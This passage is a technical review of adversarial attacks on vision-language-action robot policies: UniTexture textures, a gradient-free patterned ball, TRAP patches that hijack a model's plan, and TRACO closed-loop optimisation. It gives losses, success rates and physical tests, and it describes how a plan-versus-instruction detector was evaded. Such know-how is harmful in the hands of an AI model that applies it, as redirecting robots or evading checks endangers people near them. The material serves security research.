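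$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\Big[v\big(A^{*\tau}, o(T), \ell\big)_{h,z} - \big(A^{*}-\epsilon\big)_{h,z}\Big]^2 ,$$

where $z$ picks out vertical movement. Like the attack on diffusion policies by Chen, Xue and Chen, this avoids following the gradient through every refinement step. According to Dai and colleagues, Tex3D instead used changes in visual features as a stand-in for the actions of the $\pi$ models.

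At each decision, the researchers also computed the action the policy would have taken in the same state without the texture. The last two columns of the table show the average shift from that action, as a percentage of a full upward command. The other figures are failure rates in percent, from 100 trials per setting.

| Policy, suite and object | No attack | Random texture | UniTexture | Shift, random texture | Shift, UniTexture |
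|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial, plate | 16 | 20 | 47 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, bowl | 16 | 47 | 75 | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, plate | 20 | 33 | 42 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| OpenVLA, Goal, bowl | 20 | 38 | 71 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial, plate | 1 | 3 | 67 | 1.8 | 10.6 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, Spatial, bowl | 1 | 2 | 60 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, Goal, plate | 3 | 3 | 23 | 0.4 | 6.6 |
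| $\pi_{0.5}$, Goal, bowl | 3 | 5 | 28 | 0.3 | 4.9 |

The adversarial textures raised the average failure rate from 10.0% to 51.6%, while random textures raised it to 18.9%. OpenVLA failed most often with the bowl in Spatial, where its actions shifted slightly downwards, the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

The attack only partly steered $\pi_{0.5}$. It shifted the model's actions upwards in every setting, but never by more than 18% of a full command. On Goal, the robot still completed over 70% of its tasks. The attack was weaker when the researchers chose downward movement as the target for the plate in Spatial, with a shift of only 2.7% and a failure rate of 9%. They suggest that a downward push often matches the arm's normal movement as it reaches for an object.

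UniTexture therefore partly achieves an action-level target on $\pi_{0.5}$ but mostly just disrupts OpenVLA. It has no task-level target and was tested only in simulation.

### A patterned ball optimised without gradients

In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned ball with a radius of 3 cm in the robot's workspace. They attacked $\pi_0$ and RDT, a diffusion-based policy for two-armed robots, in the RoboTwin simulator. Their query attack uses the robot's movements and whether it completes the task. They sought to cause any failure, with an objective that favours failed tasks, large departures from the normal path and jerky changes of direction.

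In place of gradients, the attack uses a method called simultaneous perturbation. The attacker raises or lowers every colour value in the pattern $P$ at random by a small amount $c$, runs the robot, then runs it again with all the changes reversed. If $\Delta$ is the list of random signs, the estimate of the gradient is

$$\hat g = \frac{L(P+c\Delta)-L(P-c\Delta)}{2c}\,\Delta .$$

For the toy policy $a = 2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the signs (+1, +1, −1) change the output by 0.5 per unit of $c$, so the estimated gradient is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5). The true gradient is (2, −1, 0.5), so the second and third components of the estimate have the wrong sign. But the average of the estimates over all possible combinations of signs is exactly the true gradient. Each estimate needs only two runs, however many values the pattern has. The ball's pattern has 49,152 values, which makes single estimates very noisy,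 and the optimisation took about a week.

The study reports that the ball reduced average success by 31.2 to 39.9 percentage points. The table below uses averages of the 13 individual task results, because the study's printed averages with and without the ball differ slightly from these. The hard scenes add clutter and random lighting.

| Policy and scenes | Success without ball | Success with ball | Drop in points | Relative loss |
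|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, easy | 59.5% | 27.2% | 32.3 | 54% |
| RDT, hard | 33.2% | 2.0% | 31.2 | 94% |
| $\pi_0$, easy | 76.7% | 36.8% | 39.9 | 52% |
| $\pi_0$, hard | 35.7% | 1.8% | 33.8 | 95% |

The smallest drop in points, for RDT in hard scenes, is thus a loss of nearly all successes.

Yang, Liu and colleagues did not test a plain ball or one with a random pattern, and such controls can matter a great deal. Liu, Lin and colleagues (*One Patch, Many Policies*, 2026) put a flat patch 25 cm wide under objects in LIBERO. A random pattern cut the success rate of one policy, FastWAM, from 95.5% to 62.25%. This was more than half the drop caused by their best optimised pattern, which cut the success rate to 32.5%. On another policy, LaWAM, the random pattern lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points.

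One of the ball experiments partly fills this gap. When the researchers optimised the pattern only for jerky movement, success fell by just 8 to 12 points. The ball was the same size, so its presence alone probably lowers success by no more than that.

The researchers also printed the ball and tested it on a real two-armed Aloha robot with five tasks. Average success fell by 25.6 points for RDT (from 43.2% to 17.6%) and by 31.8 points for $\pi_0$ (from 60.2% to 28.4%). The paper also reports "transfer rates" of 81.4% and 82.2%, the shares of the simulated drop that remained on the real robot, but one sentence wrongly presents them as drops in success.

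### Choosing which object is affected

An attacker can also choose which object the robot fails to handle. Liu, Lin and colleagues do this by moving the same patch from under one object to under another, without optimising it again. The robot still doesn't do anything useful for the attacker.

The manipulation attack closest to task redirection is the one in *Beyond the Patch*. The policy has learned to move a gripper with a wrist camera to a can of soup, and the attacker recolours a mustard bottle so that the gripper goes there instead. The main part of the loss is

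$$1-\cos\theta + 0.1\,\|p_{\mathrm{bottle}}-p_{\mathrm{next}}\| ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gripper's heading and the direction to the bottle, and $p_{\mathrm{next}}$ is the position the gripper would reach with its next action. Drawing the gripper towards the bottle also keeps the pattern in view. If the attack merely pushed the gripper away from the can, the camera might turn away from the bottle and the attack would lose its effect.

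Lee, Yoon and colleagues measure separately how often the gripper misses the can and how often it goes to the bottle, to distinguish failure from redirection. If the policy only reaches for objects, the attacker only has to make the gripper reach the bottle. To make a robot pick up the bottle and put it somewhere, an attacker would also have to control the grasp and the movements that follow.

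## Redirecting a robot through its intermediate reasoning

Some VLAs produce a plan before they act, such as a sentence, a box around an object or a path for the gripper. The policy then computes its actions from the image, the instruction and the plan. Developers add this step, often called chain-of-thought reasoning, because it can help with unfamiliar scenes and lets people see what the robot is about to do. In *TRAP*, Huang and colleagues attack the policy through its plan. An attacker who changes the plan may not have to control the grasp and every later movement separately, because the policy can already carry out a plan.

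They attacked three models with different kinds of plan:

- **MolmoAct** predicts a path through the image and then outputs its actions as tokens.
- **GraspVLA**, which only grasps objects, predicts a box around the target and a grasp position, then generates actions by flow matching.
- **InstructVLA** writes the next subtask in words and also generates its actions by flow matching.

### Whether the plan or the instruction governs the action

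Before building the attack, Huang and colleagues tested how much each model relies on its plan. In one experiment, the policy produced its plan as usual, but they hid the instruction while it computed its actions. In another, they paired the plan for one task with the instruction for a different task, such as a plan for reaching an orange with an instruction to pick up a knife. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the robot completed each task.

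| Model | Normal | Instruction hidden | Mixed: plan's task | Mixed: instruction's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct | 50.4 | 17.4 | 12.9 | 16.3 |
| InstructVLA | 45.2 | 40.0 | 16.4 | 13.4 |
| GraspVLA | 94.2 | 92.6 | 94.2 | 0.0 |

GraspVLA followed the plan completely. A box shows a grasping policy which object to take, so the instruction probably has little to add.

Once InstructVLA had a plan, it did almost as well without the instruction, perhaps because its plan is a subtask in words that repeats most of the instruction. MolmoAct did much worse without the instruction. When the plan and the instruction gave different tasks, neither model clearly followed one over the other, and each completed neither task in at least 70% of trials. The conflict did not cause all of these failures, since both models fail about half the time anyway. Even so, a wrong plan seems more likely to make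 these two models fail than to make them do the task in the plan.

Studies of a fourth model, DeepThinkVLA, disagree about how much the plan matters. This model writes a plan in words before each chunk of ten actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) replaced the object names in either the plan or the instruction with wrong ones. They used LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene and only language determines which task to do. Wrong names in the plan lowered the success rate from 97.3% to 76.5%. With wrong names in the instruction, the model also wrote a wrong plan, and success fell to 11.5%. Giving it the correct plan with the wrong instruction raised success to 59.3%, so the model was using both texts.

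These figures count only the user's task, so they do not measure redirection. The researchers looked at five episodes of one task with a wrong plan. The robot completed the task in three and went for the object the plan wrongly named in the other two.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that changing the same model's plan had almost no effect on its success rate. They ran 100 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with added objects and altered textures and lighting. The robot succeeded in 86% of episodes with its own plan, and in 87% to 91% when they corrected the plan, reversed one kind of claim in it, replaced it with gibberish or removed it.

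The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Trinh and colleagues found that wrong names in the plan lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points on the other three LIBERO suites, where the scene alone determines more of what the robot should do. An experiment with 100 episodes could easily miss an effect that small. Karnik and colleagues also left the correct instruction in place, as an attacker using a patch would have to.

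### One loss for the plan and the action

TRAP is a white-box patch attack. To get its targets, the attacker first gives the policy the instruction for the desired task, runs it without a patch, and records the images, plans and actions. In the reinforcement-learning attacks described earlier, the attacker often had to train a second policy to find out which actions served the new goal. A VLA that can already perform both the original task and the attacker's can provide this information without a second policy.

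The attacker then gives the policy the user's instruction and adjusts the patch so that the policy produces the recorded plan and actions anyway. With $\tilde o$ for an image containing the patch, $\ell$ for the user's instruction, $r^*$ for the target plan and $a^*$ for the target action, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log P\big(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t}, \tilde o, \ell\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{action}}\big(\tilde o, \ell, r^*, a^*\big).$$

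The first term makes each token of the target plan more likely, given the tokens before it. The second depends on how the policy outputs actions. For MolmoAct, which uses tokens, it is

$$L_{\mathrm{action}} = -\log P\big(a^* \mid r^*, \tilde o, \ell\big).$$

For the other two models, it is the squared distance between the paths that the predicted and target actions would trace. The weight $\lambda$ is 2 for InstructVLA and 1 for the others.

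Suppose the user asks for an apple and the attacker's target plan is "pick up the orange". The policy already assigns a high probability to "pick up the", so the patch mainly has to change the last word. Raising the probability of "orange" from 1% to 90% lowers that word's loss from 4.6 to 0.1. An attack on the actions alone has to change many numbers at every step, while the policy's plan still leads to the apple.

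### How often the robot did the attacker's task

Huang and colleagues used five pairs of tasks for each model. In most of them, the user asked for one object and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up another. GraspVLA ran in LIBERO, and the other two models ran in SimplerEnv, another simulated manipulation benchmark. The researchers optimised each patch on 25 arrangements of the objects and ran five trials on each, then tested it on ten new arrangements.

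Their "attack success rate", given here in percent, is a true target completion rate.

| Attack | MolmoAct | InstructVLA | GraspVLA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 3.39 | 0.32 | 1.56 |
| Actions only | 9.68 | 6.77 | 0.00 | 5.48 |
| Plan only | 49.52 | 4.03 | 69.04 | 40.86 |
| Plan and actions (TRAP) | 48.06 | 33.71 | 75.84 | 52.54 |
| TRAP, new arrangements | 48.00 | 31.60 | 75.20 | 51.60 |

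With random patches, the robots rarely did the attacker's task, so TRAP was redirecting them rather than succeeding by chance. It also worked almost as well on new arrangements of the objects, so an attacker may not need to know exactly where they will be.

These rates should be compared with how often each policy can do such tasks when asked. MolmoAct succeeded in only 50.4% of normal trials in the earlier experiment, so TRAP's 48.06% may be close to the highest rate possible on this model. The comparison is rough because the earlier experiment covered ten pairs of tasks, and only five of them were used here.

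GraspVLA's results fit the earlier experiments. Its actions follow its plan, so attacking the actions alone never worked, while attacking the plan alone worked in 69% of trials.

The results for MolmoAct are more surprising. When given another task's plan, the model did that task in only 12.9% of the mixed trials, but a patch optimised only to change the plan succeeded 49.52% of the time. The patch probably also affects the actions directly, because the policy computes them from the image containing the patch. In one example, the user asked for an orange and the attacker wanted a can of cola. The patch shifted the model's attention (the weight it gives to different parts of the image) from the orange to the can.

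The size of the patch also mattered. With a small patch, MolmoAct followed the user's instruction. With a slightly larger one, the arm hardly moved. It switched to the attacker's task only when the patch was larger still.

### Why changing only the plan failed on InstructVLA

On InstructVLA, the plan-only patch made the model write the attacker's subtask, but the policy kept repeating the same action. As a result, the robot completed that subtask in only 4.03% of trials, about as often as with random noise.

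Huang and colleagues compared the model's internal vectors with and without an attack. The plan-only patch had moved the vectors far from their normal values, so the part of the model that generates actions received input very different from its usual input. This had not happened when the researchers hid the instruction, because the image was unaltered. Adding the action loss kept the vectors much closer to normal and raised target completion to 33.71%.

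The plan-only attack on InstructVLA was in effect untargeted, although anyone who judged it by the plan would have thought the attacker was in control.

### The hijack score

To measure partial redirection, Huang and colleagues compare the robot's path with two normal paths, one for the attacker's task and one for the user's. If $s_A$ and $s_U$ are the similarities to these two paths, the hijack score is

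$$H = \frac{s_A - s_U}{s_A + s_U}.$$

They compute similarity with dynamic time warping, which matches points along two paths even if the robot moves faster on one of them. The score ranges from −1 to 1. If the robot's path has a similarity of 0.6 to the attacker's path and 0.3 to the user's, the score is 0.33. A score near 0 means the robot's path resembles both about equally, which can happen when the arm did neither task.

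On MolmoAct, TRAP had a slightly lower target completion rate than the plan-only attack but a higher hijack score (0.39 compared with 0.34). On new arrangements, its completion rate hardly changed, but its hijack score fell to 0.18. The robot still did the attacker's task about as often, but its paths were less like the normal one. An arm that follows the attacker's path closely but misses the object still gets a high score, so the score is useful alongside the completion rate but cannot replace it.

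### Other arrangements, wordings and models

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, reran TRAP on InstructVLA with five task pairs of their own. The plan-only attack again did poorly, with a success rate of 11.2%, while the full attack reached 64.0%. The full attack's rate fell to 44.0% on new arrangements, a much larger drop than Huang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Ye and colleagues optimised each patch on five arrangements instead of 25. Feedback from the robot's own execution, their main subject, raised the full attack's rates from 64.0% to 72.8% and from 44.0% to 53.6%.

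The attack is more sensitive to the user's wording. Huang and colleagues tested this on tasks where TRAP had worked especially well, for example by rewording "pick orange" as "grasp the orange" or "please pick orange". The table gives target completion rates in percent, with the results from Ye and colleagues in the last row.

| Model and study | Original wording | Paraphrased | Extra words added |
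|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Huang and colleagues | 72.0 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| InstructVLA, Huang and colleagues | 67.4 | 15.7 | 27.9 |
| InstructVLA, Ye and colleagues | 64.0 | 24.4 | 16.8 |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the patch becomes linked to the name of an object and works whenever the user mentions it. The MolmoAct results are consistent with this, but the InstructVLA results are not, because most of the effect disappeared even though the word "orange" was still in the instruction.

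To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues optimised one patch for several instructions at once, aiming to cause the same behaviour whatever the user asked for. When the instructions referred to objects in the scene, the patch worked in 0.7% of trials on MolmoAct, 6% on GraspVLA and 25% on InstructVLA. With instructions that did not fit the scene, such as "pick up the box" when there was no box, the rates were 35.7%, 21% and 65%. The policy is easier to redirect when it has no sensible task to do. For ordinary requests, the attacker still has to guess roughly what the user will say.

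The patches also lost most of their effect on related versions of the same models. Huang and colleagues optimised a patch on a MolmoAct model further trained on a robot dataset, then used it on the version without that training. Target completion fell from 48.05% to 18.39%. On InstructVLA, it fell from 33.10% to 9.20% when they moved the patch to a version that also receives the robot's joint readings. The hijack score there was −0.17, so the robot's path was closer to the user's task than to the attacker's. These are relative falls of about 62% and 72%, even though the attacker had full access to a closely related model, yet Huang and colleagues describe the transfer as strong.

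### A printed patch on a real arm

For the physical test, Huang and colleagues used GraspVLA to control a Franka arm with two cameras. They printed a patch 20 cm square and placed it on the table. When optimising the patch, they had accounted for the angle of the table and for how printed colours look to a camera. The user told the robot to pick up a carrot, and the attacker wanted it to pick up a knife.

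The patch corrupted at least one step of the plan in 13 of the 15 trials (87%). The robot completed the target action, picking up the knife, in five of the 15 (33%). With so few trials, the true completion rate could be from about 12% to 62%.

Huang and colleagues identify two main reasons the attack failed. Large arm movements changed the camera images so much that they no longer resembled those used to optimise the patch. In other trials, GraspVLA drew its box around the patch instead of the knife, perhaps because the patch had come to look like the knife during optimisation. This made the plan wrong, but not in the way the attacker wanted. The random starting noise in flow matching also adds variation.

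Objects that cover the patch can also weaken the attack. In simulation, hiding 10% of the patch at its centre reduced target completion to 2.8% on MolmoAct, 20% on InstructVLA and zero on GraspVLA. Hiding the same area at the edge weakened the attack less, with rates of 44.4%, 62.9% and 8.6%.

In further physical tests, the researchers enlarged the patch to 57 by 43 cm, about six times its original area, and used it as a tablecloth under the objects. At this size, more of the pattern remains visible around them. The patch could still redirect the robot from the carrot to the knife when the researchers changed the arrangement, the lighting or the number of other objects. In another task, the robot picked up scissors when the user had asked for a mouse.

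### Checking the plan against the instruction

TRAP leaves the user's instruction unchanged and gives the robot a plan for a different task. Huang and colleagues therefore propose a separate, lightweight detector that compares the task implied by the plan with the instruction. They did not test the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it.

Such an attacker defeated a similar check on DeepThinkVLA. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026) tested a check that compares the object, direction and gripper state in the plan with the instruction. It flagged 98.9% of plans with a wrong object name and 6.3% of normal plans. When the attacker put the correct name back into the corrupted plan, the check flagged only 5.5%, although the robot's task success fell by as much as before. This attacker could edit the plan's text directly, however, and an attacker with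 only a patch may find it harder to make the policy write such a plan.

A robot's actions may also differ from its plan, even when the plan matches the instruction. When DeepThinkVLA's plan mentioned grasping or releasing something, Karnik and colleagues found that the gripper's fingers moved as described in only 9.0% of cases. They moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. An attack on such a policy could change the actions while the plan still passed a check against the instruction.

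The check should work better on GraspVLA because its actions follow its plan closely, though this also makes the model easy to hijack. But GraspVLA's plan is a bounding box rather than a sentence, so the detector would have to recognise the object inside it. If the detector uses the same camera image, its input will also contain the patch.

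## Redirecting a robot with feedback from its own execution

TRAP fits its patch to a recording of the robot doing the attacker's task without a patch. But the patch changes the robot's actions, so the robot soon reaches states that aren't in the recording.

Suppose that in the recording, the gripper comes down directly over an orange and closes at step 20. With the patch in view, the gripper arrives 3 cm too far to the left. If the patch makes the robot reproduce the recorded action perfectly, the gripper closes on nothing. The attacker now needs a 3 cm movement to the right, which the recording does not contain at that point.

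Such drift usually helps an attacker who only wants the robot to fail, but an attacker who wants it to do a particular task has to keep the drift small or correct it.

Ye and colleagues illustrate the problem with four perturbations in one simulated scene. Three were fitted to recorded images, and the researchers optimised the fourth with feedback from the robot's own runs. The first three reproduced the target actions on the recorded images more accurately, but they led the robot further from the target path and failed, while the fourth succeeded. The example shows that a perturbation with a lower loss on recorded images can be a worse attack, though one chosen scene cannot show how common this is.

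### A bound on the drift

Puthumanaillam and colleagues prove a limit on how far an attacked robot can end up from where the attacker wants it. They derived it for altered instructions, but the same steps work for altered images.

The proof compares two runs from the same starting state. In the reference run, a controller $u^*$ completes the attacker's task. In practice, this controller is the same policy with the attacker's instruction and no perturbation. In the attacked run, the perturbed policy $u$ controls the robot. Let $s^*_k$ and $s_k$ be the states of the two runs at step $k$, and $d_k$ the distance between them. The action error is

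$$e_k = \| u(s_k) - u^*(s_k) \| .$$

Both actions here are for $s_k$, the state the attacked robot has actually reached. An attacker who uses recorded images instead measures the error in the wrong states.

The next distance depends on how far apart the robots already are and how differently they now act. If $L_s$ and $L_u$ are the largest factors by which the physics can magnify a difference in state and a difference in action, then

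$$d_{k+1} \le L_s\, d_k + L_u\, \| u(s_k) - u^*(s^*_k) \| .$$

The two actions can differ for two reasons. The perturbed policy makes an error of $e_k$, and the reference controller would itself act differently in the two states, by at most $L_* d_k$. Adding these gives

$$d_{k+1} \le \alpha\, d_k + L_u\, e_k, \qquad \alpha = L_s + L_u L_* .$$

At every step, the old distance grows or shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ and a new error joins it. Since both runs start in the same state, $d_0 = 0$. The distance after one step is then at most $L_u e_0$, after two steps at most $\alpha L_u e_0 + L_u e_1$, and after $K$ steps

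$$d_K \le L_u \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\, e_k .$$

The table shows the bound for an error of 1 cm at every step, with $L_u = 1$.

| Growth factor $\alpha$ | Weight of the first error after 10 steps | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.39 | 6.5 cm | 9.9 cm |
| 1 | 1 | 10 cm | 50 cm |
| 1.1 | 2.36 | 15.9 cm | 1,164 cm |

With a factor below 1, old errors fade and the robot stays near the reference path. With a factor of 1, errors add up. With a factor of 1.1, early errors do the most harm, and after ten steps the first error counts more than twice as much as the last.

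A step here means one decision by the policy, which may cover several actions. In the tests by Puthumanaillam and colleagues, OpenVLA made a new decision after every action, $\pi_{0.5}$ after every five, and SmolVLA, a small model, after every ten. Policies that take more actions per decision make fewer decisions per task, but each error affects a longer stretch of movement.

The bound can also guarantee that an attack succeeds. Suppose the attacker wants a bowl on a plate, and the bowl counts as on the plate if the final state is within 12 cm of the reference run's. After ten steps with a growth factor of 1, the drift is at most 10 cm, so the attack must succeed. With a factor of 1.1, the bound no longer guarantees this. Similarly, the user's task must fail if the reference run stays outside a large enough margin around the states in which that task is done.

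These are worst cases. Errors in different directions can cancel, and an attack can succeed even when the bound is too large to be useful, as the table's 1,164 cm would be for any tabletop arm. The proof also assumes that small differences have proportionately small effects, which Puthumanaillam and colleagues concede may not hold when the robot makes or breaks contact with something. A gripper that is 1 cm off may still grasp the bowl, or it may miss it. The bound therefore predicts success rates poorly, but it shows that the attacker has to reduce the action error in the states that the attacked robot reaches.

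### DAgger and the states an expert never visits

Researchers who train robots by imitation met this problem long before anyone attacked a VLA. A policy that copies an expert learns only from states the expert visited. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an earlier result that a policy with an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. A policy that errs 1% of the time in those states could make up to 100 mistakes in 100 steps, rather than the one expected if errors did not compound.

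Their remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner first trains on the expert's demonstrations and then controls the system itself. For each state the learner reached, the expert provides the action the learner should have taken. These labeled states join the dataset, the learner trains again on all of it, and the cycle repeats. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to $T$.

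Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race, a policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it saw, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so a policy trained only on the expert's play got stuck when it was right next to one, having never learned what to do there.

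Continuous movements can make the problem much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's execution error exceeds its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. In their simulation, a diffusion policy strayed less than a simple imitator, and a diffusion policy that acted in chunks strayed even less. They also proved that simple imitation works well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

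An attacker who works from recordings faces much the same problem as an imitation learner, because the perturbation has to make the policy, given the user's instruction, imitate what the same policy would do given the attacker's instruction.

### How TRACO updates a perturbation

TRACO, which Ye and colleagues released in October 2026, applies DAgger's principle to images. It is a white-box method that can improve existing attacks, including TRAP. The perturbation, either a faint change to the whole image or a patch, stays the same throughout an episode.

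In each round, the attacker runs the robot with the user's instruction and the current perturbation, and records the states the robot reaches. At selected states, the attacker queries the same policy with the clean image and the attacker's instruction, which gives the action the policy would take there if the user had asked for the attacker's task. In the orange example, that action would probably be the missing 3 cm movement to the right.

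With $\ell_U$ for the user's instruction and $\ell_A$ for the attacker's, the loss at a recorded image $o_i$ is

$$L_i(\delta) = D\big(\pi(o_i+\delta,\ \ell_U),\ \pi(o_i,\ \ell_A)\big).$$

The measure $D$ depends on the policy's output and on the attack that TRACO is improving. For TRAP, it covers both the plan and the action. After several gradient steps on this loss, the attacker runs the robot again to collect new states and targets.

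The robot can still get stuck when the average loss is low. If it never grasps the orange, better actions for carrying it don't help. Because the same perturbation affects every decision, changing it to improve the grasp may worsen the robot's approach to the orange.

TRACO therefore tracks how far the robot gets. It compares the gripper's position with a successful run of the attacker's task at a series of checkpoints. On LIBERO, the robot passes a checkpoint if its gripper is within 4 cm of the reference position. Suppose it passes the first four and is 7 cm off at the fifth. The fourth checkpoint is then the frontier, where progress stalls, and the first three are earlier behaviour worth keeping. With $\bar L_F$ and $\bar L_P$ for the average losses at the frontier and at the earlier checkpoints, the attacker minimises

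$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar L_F^{\,2} + \bar L_P^{\,2}\big).$$

Squaring the averages gives more weight to the larger one. If the loss is 0.6 at the frontier and 0.2 before it, the frontier has three times as much influence on the next update. If the attack then starts to damage the approach, the loss before the frontier rises and regains weight.

The checkpoints measure only position, so an arm that follows the right path with an empty gripper passes them all. The method also uses the policy itself as the expert, which is weaker than the human driver and near-optimal planner used in DAgger's experiments. If the policy can't recover from an awkward state, its actions there may not help.

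### Large gains for whole images, small ones for patches

Ye and colleagues tested TRACO on five VLAs in LIBERO, with five pairs of tasks for each type of perturbation. They optimised the perturbations on ten layouts per pair and tested them on ten new ones, with five runs each. They compared TRACO with an offline attack that matches actions from recorded runs of the target task. The table gives target completion rates on the new layouts, in percent.

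| Policy | Whole image, offline | Whole image, TRACO | Patch, offline | Patch, TRACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 45.6 | 79.6 | 54.0 | 67.2 |
| GR00T | 60.0 | 93.6 | 39.6 | 48.0 |
| LangForce | 77.6 | 81.6 | 68.8 | 68.4 |
| FAST | 8.8 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 51.6 |
| OFT | 24.0 | 79.6 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Mean | 43.2 | 75.9 | 46.2 | 50.6 |

Random noise never made a robot complete the attacker's task on these layouts, so the figures reflect redirection. Using only recordings, the offline attack redirected the robot in more than 40% of trials with either type of perturbation, so drift makes redirection harder but does not rule it out.

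For whole-image changes, feedback raised the rate for every policy and increased the mean by nearly 33 percentage points. For patches, the mean rose by only 4.4 points, and the rate for OFT, a model that outputs actions by direct regression, fell from 23.2% to 18.0%. Each of these rates is based on only five patches, so the drop may be due to chance, though OFT's rate also fell on the layouts used for optimisation.

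When the attacker could change the whole image, feedback helped most against OFT, so the model is not unusually resistant. A patch covering 3.5% of the image may be unable to make OFT produce the actions needed to redirect the robot, however good the targets are.

The two halves of the table are not directly comparable because their task pairs differ. With patches, most pairs had the robot put a different item in a basket. With whole-image changes, the attacker often wanted a different kind of action, such as opening a drawer when the user had asked the robot to push a plate in front of the stove. A robot could do both. Ye and colleagues would count doing both as a successful attack, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues would not, because they require the user's task to fail.

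On InstructVLA, adding feedback strengthened two attacks and weakened a third. TRAP's full attack gained nearly ten points on new layouts, and its plan-only version rose from 10.4% to 20.0%, but the attack on actions alone fell from 9.6% to 7.2%.

### Which parts of the method help

Ye and colleagues used PI, a flow-matching policy modelled on $\pi_0$, to test TRACO with parts removed. The table again gives target completion on new layouts, in percent.

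| Version | Whole image | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets, random choice of states | 35.2 | 49.6 |
| New targets each round, random choice of states | 54.8 | 62.4 |
| New targets each round, states chosen by progress | 79.6 | 67.2 |

Both parts matter for whole-image changes, but most of the gain for patches comes from the new targets. The first row is a weaker baseline than the separate offline attack, which reached 45.6% and 54.0% on the same policy. New targets alone add about nine points over that offline attack in each case.

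Other measurements fit this explanation. The researchers made one perturbation with fixed targets and another with new targets, collected the states the robot reached under each, and tested both perturbations on all of those states. The one made with new targets had a 30% lower mean squared action error. Choosing states by progress also made the optimisation steadier. The robot got further than in the previous round 61.6% of the time, up from 27.5%, and less far 7.7% of the time, down from 21.9%.

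Unlike DAgger, TRACO discards the states from earlier rounds. When Ye and colleagues kept them and sampled from the whole history, target completion on PI fell from 54.8% to 30.0%, lower than with fixed targets. They point out that earlier perturbations may lead to states that the current one no longer reaches. DAgger retrains a whole policy, which can learn what to do in many different states, but a single faint pattern can probably work in far fewer, so fitting it to states that no longer occur makes it less effective in the ones that do.

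The attack's success also depends on its settings. For a flow-matching policy, the attacker compares the perturbed and target outputs at certain points in the refinement. Success rates on PI ranged from 78.4% to 90.8% depending on the points chosen, and the setting used for the main result was among the worst. Raising the tolerance at the checkpoints from 4 cm to 16 cm sharply reduced success on new layouts, because robots that had strayed far still counted as on course.

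### Computing cost and a test on a real arm

Running the robot adds work, but TRACO was still faster than the offline attacks. For whole-image changes on PI, it took about 89 minutes per pair of tasks on one A100 graphics processor, including 39 minutes for the runs and new targets, while the offline attack took about 396 minutes. For patches on InstructVLA, TRACO took 353 minutes and TRAP took 513. Part of the difference comes from the chosen settings, because the offline attacks always made 8,000 updates, whereas TRACO could stop once every run succeeded. TRACO ran the robot 50 to 56 times per pair on average, always in simulation.

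For the physical test, the researchers attacked a GR00T policy on a small SO-101 arm. The user asked for a toy bee, and the attacker wanted the robot to pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the robot picked up the bee in all 15 trials when asked for the bee, and the watch in 14 of 15 when asked for the watch. With a printed TRACO patch on the wall, it picked up the watch instead of the bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for a patch from the offline attack.

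Both patches clearly redirected the arm some of the time, but the evidence that feedback caused the difference between them is weaker. If the two patches were equally effective, a gap this large would occur by chance in about a quarter of such experiments.

### New wordings and related models

Feedback adapts a perturbation to new states but not to new instructions, because every run uses the same wording. In the whole-image tests on LIBERO, changing the wording did not lower the mean rate on new layouts, which was 75.9% with the original wording, 76.0% with paraphrases and 77.0% when the researchers added a sentence about the scene.

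On InstructVLA, the success rate of TRAP with feedback fell from 53.6% to 17.2% when the instruction was paraphrased and to 13.2% when the extra sentence was added. Without feedback, the corresponding rates were 24.8% and 18.8%, so TRAP did worse with feedback than without it in both cases. The two tests differ in model, simulator and type of perturbation, and any of these might explain why one attack survived rewording and the other did not.

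The patches also transferred poorly. Ye and colleagues tested patches made for InstructVLA on a version of the model that writes no plan and receives the robot's joint readings. The robot completed the attacker's task at most 12.0% of the time on the original layouts and 8.0% on new ones. On average, its path was closer to the user's task than to the attacker's.

### What a real attacker would need

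TRACO's attacker has the policy's parameters, can run the robot dozens of times per pair of tasks, and knows roughly what the user will say. All of this is easy to get for a public model in a public simulator. To attack a robot in someone's kitchen, the attacker would need the exact version of the model that controls it, since the patches were much less effective against even a closely related version. Fifty trial runs on the victim's robot would also be hard to hide, so the attacker would have to build a copy of the robot and its surroundings or simulate them accurately.

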